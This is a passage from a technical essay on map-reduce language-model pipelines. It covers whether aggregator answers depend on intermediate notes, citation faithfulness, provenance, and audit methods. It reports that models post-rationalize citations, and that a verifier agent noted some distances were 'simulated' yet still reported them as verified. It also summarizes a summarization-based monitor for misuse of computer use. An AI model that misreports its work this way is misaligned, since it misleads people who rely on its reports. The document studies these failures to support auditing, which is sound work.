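Changing one field changes the total by exactly the right amount: Yᵢ\* = Y + vᵢ\* − vᵢ. Nobody needs to run 20 edits to establish this, because the rule is in the code. But the program can't repair a wrong record:

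| State of the records | Program's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| All six accurate | 3 | 3 |
| Record 2 wrongly reports a failure | 4 | 3 |
| Record 6 misses its failure | 2 | 3 |
| Both mistakes | 3 | 3 |

In the last row the two mistakes cancel out, so even a correct total doesn't show that the records are right.

The program computes the answer only from the fields, so the answer can disagree with the sentences beside them. If record 6 describes a failed valve but has "no" in the failure field, an engineer who reads the sentences will count three failures and the program will count two.

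Fixed fields can also prevent some of the losses described earlier. A map call can be required to list every batch number it finds, whether or not the number seems relevant. A program can then match the batch number from report 2 to the recall in report 5. This works only if the developer included a field for batch numbers before the map calls ran.

Database researchers have built systems for this kind of pipeline. These systems use "semantic operators", which are steps such as map, filter and reduce that a developer describes in ordinary language and a model carries out. In *DocETL* (2024), each map or reduce step has a prompt and an output schema, which lists the fields to fill in. The reduce step groups records that share a key, such as a valve number, and writes one output per group. A "resolve" step merges different names for the same thing, such as "inlet valve 2" and "IV-2". A model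 runs this step, so it could wrongly merge two valves before any program counts them.

*Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing* (Wei, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer optimizer for the same system. The optimizer can replace a model-run step with generated Python code. It tries many versions of a pipeline on sample data and keeps those with the best combinations of accuracy and cost. It treats code as free, which favors versions that replace model-run steps with code. But it doesn't score how tightly the answer depends on the records, so it may keep a model-run reduce step if that is more accurate.

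One of their examples shows why it might be. Public defenders in a California city search police reports and trial transcripts for circumstances that lengthen a sentence, such as threatening someone with a firearm. A map step that extracts short passages may do better when judged alone, but longer passages may give a better final result because a later reduce step can use the context to remove duplicates and false positives. A simple count would not use that context. This fits Somov and colleagues' tool test, where a program made answers follow the intermediate structures but often lowered accuracy.

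### Looking up stored answers

Many questions need a model's judgment at every step except the last. The lookup-only instruction that Zhang and colleagues gave their recursive language model is one design for such questions. It had five parts:

1. Have one sub-call split the problem into subproblems, copy each question word for word, and list which answers each one needs.
2. Send every subproblem that is ready to a sub-call, and paste in the earlier answers it needs.
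3. Check each answer before anything else uses it, either with a second sub-call or by testing whether the value is plausible.
4. Store checked answers in a dictionary, and treat any value that isn't there as nonexistent.
5. Build the final answer only by looking up values in the dictionary.

The table shows the percentage of LongCoT-mini's linked problems that GPT-5.2 solved. The single call received similar hints, without the details about sub-calls.

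| Setup | Overall | Math | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| Single call with hints | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| Recursive | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Recursive with full instruction | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

The 15-point gain can't be credited to lookup because all five parts changed at once. Most of the gain came from mathematics and computer science, where the recursive system had done much worse than a single call. The prompt includes a warning to the root that trying to "think harder" in its Python session scores about 0%, so much of the improvement may come from stopping the root from solving problems itself. The hints alone weren't enough, since they made the single call worse overall.

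The final answer is also less closely tied to the stored answers than the word "only" suggests. The prompt lets the root use another sub-call to aggregate results "if needed", and the root writes the answer file itself, so it could write something that isn't in the dictionary. The solve rate doesn't show how often this happened. A developer who wants a guarantee could have ordinary software build the answer from the dictionary and give the root no other way to submit one.

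These problems also differ from a long document split into chunks, because later sub-calls receive earlier answers. An equivalent for the six reports would store one checked value per report and have a program read the values out.

### Selecting one output

A selector returns one of the chunk notes unchanged. The model should output only the note's number and let a program copy the text, because a model can alter a note when retyping it. If the question were which valve seized shut, the selector would return note 3. It can't answer how many valves failed, because none of the six notes contains the total.

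Copying guarantees that the answer contains only text the map calls wrote, but it doesn't guarantee that the selector chose that text for a good reason. A selector could pick note 3 because the model's training data included a news story about the valve described in that note. If someone then edited note 3 to describe a different valve, the selector might still return it, and the answer would contain the edited text.

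Studies disagree about whether it is better to select one candidate answer or write a new one from several candidates. In *When Agents Disagree* (2026), selecting one candidate did far better than having Claude Sonnet blend the candidates in a single round (a standardized difference of 3.86). The paper's explanation is that blending dilutes the best candidate. But *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that writing a new answer beat selection by a large margin on open-ended research tasks, where the good material was spread over several candidates. Selection was more competitive on search questions, where candidates tended to be clearly right or clearly wrong.

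A model that writes a new answer, unlike one that selects a candidate, can be correct when every candidate is wrong. This happened on about 1% of questions in *Compute as Teacher* (2025). But for someone who relies on the candidates as a record, each of those answers is an override. Models may also make little use of the freedom to write. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites earlier work in which newly written answers were often copies of one input.

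In all these studies, each candidate attempted the whole task. Most map-reduce questions are more like the open-ended research tasks, so selection will usually suit only simple lookups.

### A deterministic merge

Some systems look like selectors but give the aggregator much more freedom. *ORCH* (Zhou and Chan, 2026) describes a "deterministic" system for multiple-choice questions. One model splits a question into three subquestions, such as checking a concept or eliminating options. Three models from different companies each write an analysis of about 500 words. A merging model then reads the question and the three analyses and returns one letter.

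"Deterministic" here means that the rules for assigning and combining work are fixed and that the models run at temperature 0, where they choose the most probable token at each step. The merging model can return a letter that none of the three proposed. It also receives the full question and its options, so it can solve the problem itself. In the majority-vote version that Zhou and Chan use for comparison, a program counts the three letters and breaks ties with a fixed rule, so the answer depends much more closely on those letters.

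A fixed procedure makes results easier to repeat, but it does not ensure that the answer depends on the intermediate outputs. For example, an aggregator that outputs 3 whatever the notes contain is deterministic, but its answer does not depend on the notes.

### Citing a note for each claim

A model has to write reports and summaries, but a developer can require it to cite a note for every claim, as in "Three valves failed [1, 3, 6]." A program can then check that every sentence has a citation, that each cited note exists, and that the number of notes cited matches the count in the sentence.

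Those checks don't catch omissions. "Two valves failed [1, 3]" passes all of them because both cited notes record failures. One remedy is to make the aggregator list every note as either used or set aside, with a reason, and have a program confirm that all six appear. The engineer can then look up the entry for note 6.

In practice, errors in the last step are often in the citations themselves. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied "deep research" systems, in which several agents search the web, write notes and pass them to an orchestrator that assembles a cited report. The researchers compared each agent's sentences with the inputs it had received, then traced faulty sentences in the final report back to where the fault began.

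In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the faults began with the orchestrator. About 30% of the orchestrator's faults were claims that its inputs didn't fully support. The rest were citation problems: claims with no citation, claims with too few citations, and claims based on uncited input. A model judged the faults, and its labels matched human annotators' labels on 76% of 50 test sentences.

Another system, MS-Agent, sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of web pages. Hirsch and colleagues count this as an error because readers of the report can't follow those citations. An engineer with access to the notes would want them, along with a citation from each note to its source.

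### Was the cited note used?

A citation can be correct even if the cited text did not affect the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) set three conditions for a faithful citation. The model must have received the cited document, the document must support the statement, and it must have a causal effect on the statement. A model can fail the third condition by answering from memory and then citing whichever document seems to match, which Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call post-rationalization. Systems that search for supporting documents only after writing an answer cannot meet the third condition.

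They tested Command R+, a model built to answer from retrieved documents. They took a short cited phrase from one of its answers, added it to a document the model hadn't cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

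Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, point out that these rates need a control, because a model might cite the same document without the added phrase. The problem is worst for documents the model had already cited for something else. When they counted any citation of such a document, the rate was 100% even without the added phrase. The earlier 55% may therefore consist largely of citations that were already there.

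In their own main test, they added four words from an answer to a relevant passage that the model hadn't cited. Qwen2.5-7B then moved its citation to that passage for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 3% on a set based on web text. With the words removed, the rate was zero by design. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still in its prompt.

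The test measures how often added words can move a citation, not how often ordinary citations are false, so Khan and Bhuyan's description of the result as about one unfaithful citation in seven is too strong. They acknowledge that once the words are in the passage, citing it could count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. A citation that doesn't move doesn't prove that the model used the passage either, since the model may have remembered the answer and cited the right article because of its wording.

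Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't seem to help. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained this way from the same Qwen model. Two were statistically indistinguishable from the original, and one was 3 points worse on the web-text questions. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, so it may have missed small improvements. It also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search as they had in training. All four models are small, and larger ones may cite more carefully.

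Editing the cited note is the more direct test for a pipeline. If the claim stays in the answer and no other note supports it, the citation didn't show where the claim came from.

A developer can also have one call choose the notes for each sentence before the sentence is written. A separate call then writes the sentence with only those notes in its prompt, so the citation records what that call received. The model can still use information it learned in training, and the text may read less smoothly because no single call writes all of it.

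### Records of where an answer came from

Databases have a more exact version of a citation, called data lineage. *TrajectoryDB* (2026) describes it as tracing which input rows contribute to each output row. When a program counts valve failures, its lineage can show that records 1, 3 and 6 each added 1 to the count and the others added 0. If a model writes the answer instead, a log can show what the model received, but not which parts it used.

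Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, work backward from the answer instead. In the paper's notation, a model L reads a text T and a question Q and returns an answer A. A subset P of the text counts as provenance only if

L(P, Q) is equivalent to L(T, Q) = A.

The provenance is minimal if removing any one sentence from P changes the answer. This standard is stricter than having the model name its sources. When the researchers asked three models to list the sentences they had used for an answer, those sentences reproduced the answer only 65%, 74% and 53% of the time.

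Removing one sentence at a time can find a minimal set of sentences, but on documents of about 9,000 tokens it took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as answering the original question. The paper's system, BLIP, first discards large blocks that seem irrelevant and then removes sentences from what is left, which cuts the cost to roughly that of answering the original question.

The same search would work on an aggregator, with notes in place of sentences. If the aggregator counts correctly, the search would end with notes 1, 3 and 6. With the aggregator that always outputs 3, the search could remove every note without changing the answer, which would show that the answer doesn't depend on the notes. To trace the answer back to the reports, the engineer would have to repeat the search on each map call, because the method covers only one call at a time.

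A minimal set can also mislead. Lin and colleagues give the example of averaging the numbers 1 to 5. The number 3 alone reproduces the answer, but nobody would accept it as the basis for the average. Questions about absence have a similar problem. Notes 1, 3 and 6 show that at least three reports record a failure, but the engineer also needs notes 2, 4 and 5 to know that there are no more. A subset that reproduces the answer also isn't necessarily the one the model used, especially when several notes state the same fact.

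### Reopening the source without losing the record

The designs that tie the answer most closely to the intermediate outputs also prevent the aggregator from correcting errors in those outputs. Re-grounding recovered up to 40.5 points in Bu and colleagues' mathematics pipelines, but it also allows the aggregator to bypass the intermediate outputs.

*SPD-RAG* provides a rough comparison between a strict document pipeline and a single call with all the documents. The paper's stated strategy is to merge source text, but the final call it describes receives only the agents' findings, the question and a short directive, so the pipeline is strict and its aggregator writes freely. On 102 questions about sets of financial reports or academic papers, the pipeline scored 58.1 out of 100, while the single call scored 68.0 and cost about 2.6 times as much. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of strictness,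 because the document agents used a cheaper model and read only the passages their searches returned.

Hirsch and colleagues tested a limited form of re-grounding in AI-Q. They gave the orchestrator short extracts copied from single web pages instead of the researcher agents' notes, because 71% of sampled sentences in the notes had faults, compared with 4% in the extracts. In another version, they kept the notes and told the orchestrator not to use uncited information.

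| Version of AI-Q | Claims supported by their citations | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts replace the notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Instruction about citations | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

The instruction raised the share of supported claims as much as the extracts did, without giving the orchestrator any more of the source. The test used only 50 queries, and the standard errors on that measure are 3 to 4 points, so the gains are uncertain. Still, it makes sense to try the instruction, which is simpler, before giving the orchestrator more access to the source.

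The extracts also suggest that a strict pipeline can get some of the benefit of re-grounding if each map call includes exact quotations in its note. The aggregator and an auditor can then read the same source text, and a program can check that each quotation appears in the report. The evidence field in the public defenders' records serves this purpose, but it can't help with anything the map call didn't quote.

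When that isn't enough, the aggregator can ask to reopen particular passages. If notes 4 and 6 disagree about the inlet valve, it might request the inspection dates from those two reports. Software returns only those passages and logs each request. If D stands for everything in the log, including the text of the passages, the answer becomes

Y = R(q, M, D),

and the earlier inequality holds again in a wider form:

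I(C; Y | q) ≤ I(C; M, D | q).

The answer can now use only source information that appears in the notes or the log. The engineer has to read two extra passages instead of six reports. This works only if the software withholds the rest of the source and limits the number of requests, because an aggregator that reopens everything produces a log as long as the source.

A stricter version makes corrections in the intermediate records. Suppose record 2 wrongly reports an old failure at another plant. The aggregator flags it, a new map call rereads report 2, and the software saves the corrected record beside the original. The program then recounts, and its answer changes from 4 to 3. The final answer still follows from the current records, and the engineer can see what changed. A false record that looks normal may never get flagged, so rereading a few randomly chosen reports would also be sensible.

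This version risks post-rationalization. If the aggregator can word the new question and repeat it without limit, it can keep asking until a record supports the answer it was already likely to give. A developer can reduce this risk by using the original map prompt, allowing one rereading per report, and keeping every version of the record.

The simplest compromise is to run the aggregator twice, once with the notes alone and once with the source as well, and report both answers. If the engineer sees "3 from the notes, 4 with the reports", they know someone needs to check the discrepancy. This works only if the source fits in one call, and processing all of it takes extra compute.

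## What an audit of the intermediate outputs can show

Most pipelines have none of these safeguards, and the usual check is for someone to read the chunk outputs, which appeals mainly because it saves time. OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) reports that people needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than an hour to summarize it, over 50 times as long as they needed for one summarizing task in its pipeline.

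### Tracing a summary back to the book

That pipeline used GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. It summarized about 200 passages of around 600 tokens per book, then repeatedly merged the summaries. Each call also received earlier summaries from its own layer so, unlike ordinary map calls, the calls weren't independent. The merging calls did not receive the book's text.

Wu and colleagues argued that the resulting tree of summaries makes errors easier to find, because a person can use it to trace a "relatively isolated fact" back to the original text. An engineer can trace "the isolation valve seized shut" to note 3 and then to report 3, but "the plant's valves are deteriorating" is not an isolated fact and has no single source. The same problem arises in novels when resentment between two characters builds through details too small to appear in any chapter summary.

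Raters compared each summary only with its direct input. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance, and the model summarized this as a marriage proposal. A rater who saw only the passage would have had little reason to object. The whole-book summaries also got clearly lower ratings than the individual tasks, which the researchers attribute to errors accumulating from layer to layer. Good ratings at every step therefore don't guarantee a good final summary.

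The tree of summaries can expose some cases where the model used its memory instead of its input. The researchers gave the model a version of *Harry Potter* with many of the characters renamed, and it still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. Tracing that name down the tree would lead to a summary that contains it and an input that doesn't. But tracing can't catch a remembered fact that is also in the book. This is a real possibility, because GPT-3 answered questions about books and films about as well as the best published systems even without summaries.

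### What inspection found at Ought

Ought, which developed the research assistant Elicit, built a viewer called ICE that records the inputs and outputs of each step in a pipeline. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues used it in *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) to debug pipelines that answer questions about scientific papers.

One pipeline was designed to pick the most relevant paragraph of a medical paper and then answer a question from it. Asked how well patients had kept to their treatment, it got 64 of 135 answers wrong. In 51 of those, it wrongly answered that the paper didn't mention the subject. The records showed that none of the 51 chosen paragraphs mentioned it, so the answering step had responded correctly to the wrong text. Accuracy rose from 53% to 77% when the researchers supplied the right paragraphs, which confirmed that the fault lay in the selection step.

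Inspection also corrected the developers' explanation of why a change had worked. They had added two branches to decide whether a trial used a placebo. The first identified the groups of patients and checked whether any group had received a placebo. The second asked about every paragraph separately and combined the replies with a fixed rule, which makes it a small map-reduce pipeline. Accuracy on 48 trials rose from 71% to 98%.

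The first branch imitated the developers' reasoning but contributed almost nothing. Whenever it tentatively identified a placebo, it also found that patients might be able to tell which group they were in, so it returned "Unclear". Reading the intermediate outputs was enough to establish this, because a fixed rule combined the two branches and anyone could use it to work out the effect of an "Unclear".

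Reppert and colleagues always had the correct answer when they inspected a run, and they were looking for faults to fix. An auditor deciding whether to trust a new answer has a harder job. Reppert and colleagues also argue that if a separate call receives written reasoning and no other information it could use to solve the task directly, the reasoning must be part of the causal chain. That is right, but the condition is hard to meet, since the model's memory and the wording of the question both count as other information.

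### Monitoring AI use through summaries

Anthropic has used a true map-reduce pipeline to look for misuse of the feature that lets Claude operate a computer (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*). One model call condenses each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a few hundred tokens. Another call reads up to hundreds of these summaries, typically from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, citing representative interactions.

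The second layer exists because some harm is visible only in aggregate. A single request to click a button could come from someone testing a website or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers. The system can also flag harms that nobody listed in advance, as it did with attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

Staff compared a sample of the interaction summaries with the originals. They judged 96% accurate enough to decide whether the use was harmful, and 98% complete enough. At a 96% rate, a report based on 300 summaries would include about 12 that weren't accurate enough. These errors hardly matter for detecting a click farm, where the same behavior appears many times, but they could matter a lot if the only evidence of harm is in one interaction.

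Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the user-level reports is harder to measure. When a report seemed to show a violation, reviewers read the cited interactions and also a random sample. The random sample is a good precaution because a model will probably cite interactions that support its conclusion. The reviewers found the reports highly reliable, but the post gives no figure for this and describes no similar check on users whose reports looked harmless. It therefore offers little evidence about how much misuse the reports missed.

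Nobody tested whether the reports depended on the interaction summaries, but that dependence may not matter much for this use. Reviewers checked the original interactions to confirm a violation, so they used the reports mainly to decide where to look. Dependence matters more when people act on an answer without checking the source.

### Three questions and four cases

An audit of the notes can ask three different questions:

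- **Are the notes true to the source?** The auditor compares each note with its report.
- **Does the answer agree with the notes?** The auditor works out what the notes imply and compares that with the answer.
- **Does the answer depend on the notes?** The auditor edits notes and reruns the aggregator or, if the aggregator is a program, reads its code.

Reading can answer the first two questions but usually not the third. The table shows what an auditor may conclude once the first and third are answered.

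| | Answer depends on the notes | Answer doesn't depend on the notes |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate notes** | The notes explain the answer, provided that they also include everything relevant. | The notes are a good guide to the reports, but they don't explain how the pipeline got its answer. |
| **Inaccurate notes** | The answer probably contains the same error. Correcting the note and rerunning the aggregator should fix it. | The notes are a poor guide to both the reports and the answer. Correcting them may change nothing. |

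An answer can agree with the notes in any of the four cases, and how much that agreement shows depends on the question. If the notes are accurate and the question is how many valves failed, the engineer can count the failures and use that number, whatever the aggregator did. But if the question is which valve most urgently needs replacing, the notes may fit several answers. Agreement then shows only that the notes don't rule the answer out, so it matters much more whether the aggregator weighed them.

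### How agreement overstates assurance

Suppose an engineer audits 1,000 answers about valve failures at many different plants and approves every answer that agrees with its notes. These invented numbers show what the engineer can't see:

| Notes | Answer depends on them? | Answers | Answers that agree with the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Yes | 630 | 630 |
| Accurate | No | 270 | 216 |
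| Inaccurate | Yes | 70 | 70 |
| Inaccurate | No | 30 | 6 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** | **922** |

The engineer approves 92% of the answers. Only 630 of the 922 approved answers (68%) have accurate notes and depend on them. Checking every note against its report would remove the 76 approvals based on inaccurate notes, but about a quarter of the remaining 846 answers still wouldn't depend on their notes.

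Approval is a reasonable guide to correctness in this example. If accurate notes always imply the right answer and inaccurate ones always imply a wrong one, 846 of the 922 approved answers are right. But the engineer may be wrong to expect the same performance elsewhere, because the aggregator may have got the 216 right from memorized news stories about well-known plants. For plants that nobody has written about, its success rate on such answers might fall from 80% to 30%. Total agreement would then drop from 92% to 79%, even with the same aggregator and equally good notes.

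### Finding the step that went wrong

When an answer is wrong, an auditor also wants to know which step caused the error. Most research on this concerns teams of AI agents. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 logs of failed runs from 127 such teams, a dataset called Who&When. They define a decisive error by an intervention. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τᵗ be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted to follow from the correction. The mistake is decisive if

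Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τᵗ) = 0.

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. This follows the logic of an edit test, with the correction as the edit. However, the three experts who labeled the logs judged the effect of a correction by reading. This took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

Models often failed to match the experts' labels. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the exact step was right 14.2% of the time. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at identifying the step was close to zero.

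Newer models do better. The table shows how often they found the exact step when they didn't have the correct answer to the task. The logs from automatically generated teams have at most ten steps, while those from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, are often much longer.

| Method | Generated teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-4o reads the whole log | 14% | 4% |
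| Claude Opus 5 reads the whole log | 46% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 builds and searches a graph of the log | 55% | 29% |

*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports the Opus 5 results. Its graph records what each part of a run received and produced, and which later parts reused it. Using the graph instead of the raw log led to correct attributions for 11 more of the 125 logs from generated teams. For an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, grouping consecutive steps by the same agent was alone enough to raise accuracy from 21% to 48%. The layout of the records can evidently matter a great deal, at least when a weaker model reads them.

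The random-guess row shows that the task is easier when logs are short. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that a method can also benefit from the labeled step's typical position in a log, and reports scores as gains over a guess based on position alone. The task also seems to be difficult mostly for runs with several agents. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves single-agent runs out of its test on a newer dataset, Who&When Pro, because methods already find the faults in nearly all of them.

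### Checking how each step used its input

A map of which steps fed which others doesn't show where an error began. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The result went to the right agent, but that agent misread it as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer.

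One system first estimates which earlier steps each step relied on. It then examines the most likely handoffs and labels each one, for example as faithful use, a new error, an inherited error or a repair. On 1,228 failed runs, it found the decisive step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than a single reading of the whole log did. In separate tests on four of the five sets of runs, the estimated links alone had mixed effects, while the handoff checks added 2.4 to 3.4 points on each set.

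Checking more handoffs didn't reliably help. Checking only the likely ones, which were 13% to 23% of all possible pairs, worked as well as or better than checking every pair on three of the sets. An auditor with 200 notes could similarly start with those the answer cites or most resembles. But a model infers the likely handoffs from the text, and Guo and colleagues treat them as plausible relations, not verified causes. The method checks agreement at each handoff, so it can't replace an edit test.

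### Evidence that nobody used

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues traced errors through 95 failed runs, mostly from the Who&When dataset. Errors typically entered about a fifth of the way through a run and passed through a median of five recorded hops (range two to eight) before the failure became visible.

In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In one case, a verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Such evidence was especially common in Magentic-One, where it appeared in 90% of 29 runs. Wang and colleagues describe all this evidence as unused, but the table behind the 90% figure counts evidence that was present, so the unused share may be a little lower.

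Claude did the annotation, and the researchers haven't yet checked its labels against human ones. In 59% of the Who&When runs, Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human-labeled decisive step. The study included only failed runs, so it can't show how often successful runs contain similar contradictions.

A plain text search of the logs, without any annotation, showed that a content filter stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of the dataset's 58 Magentic-One runs. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. For 21 of the 25, the dataset lists an agent other than the coordinator as responsible for the failure. Someone who read only the agents' messages would look for the origin of the answer in the wrong place. The same could happen in a map-reduce pipeline if the reduce call failed and the software returned a default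 answer.

These agents work in sequence, use tools, and react to each other's messages, while the map calls in a map-reduce pipeline run separately. In a strict pipeline without a collapse step, a false note is only one handoff away from the answer, so errors should be much easier to trace than in a run with five handoffs. Omissions are the exception, because a missing fact leaves no false sentence to trace.

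Two of the findings probably carry over to map-reduce pipelines. The first is ignored evidence, which resembles the overrides described earlier. The second is that 20% of the failures in the generated teams began when the manager gave its team a garbled or different task. If map calls received the wrong question in the same way, every note could be faithful to its report but useless for answering the original question.

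### An audit procedure

For a pipeline that people rely on, a reasonable audit has five steps:

1. Save every chunk output, the prompts that the map calls received, the exact text of the aggregator's input, and its raw reply.
2. Compare a random sample of notes with their chunks, and count false statements and important omissions separately.
3. Work out what all the notes together imply, and record whether the answer agrees.
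4. Edit notes behind a random sample of answers, rerun the aggregator, and record whether each answer changes to the one the edited notes imply.
5. Report the rate for each check, along with the number of cases tested.

An audit of the intermediate outputs needs planning, because the software may not keep them. LangChain's older map-reduce chain doesn't return the map results by default. A setting changes this, but it returns only the map results, so if a collapse step rewrites them, the developer has to log the aggregator's actual input separately. Rerunning the map calls later isn't a good substitute, because they may produce different outputs.

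The random sample in step 2 should include notes that report nothing relevant, since omissions are easiest to miss there. If 60 randomly chosen notes contain no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all notes contain errors. In a run with 200 notes, up to ten could still have errors.

Step 4 also needs harmless rewordings and unedited reruns as controls. If the engineer with 922 approved answers tests 50 of them and 38 follow the edits, the report should state both that 92% of answers agreed with their notes and that 76% of a sample of those followed an edit, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 86%. It should also separate private documents from well-known ones, and counting questions from open-ended ones, because a single average could hide a type of question on which the aggregator doesn't use its notes.

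A rate of 76% doesn't show which of the untested answers depended on their notes. If one of them is a count of safety failures that the engineer will have to defend, the engineer should test that answer by editing its notes.
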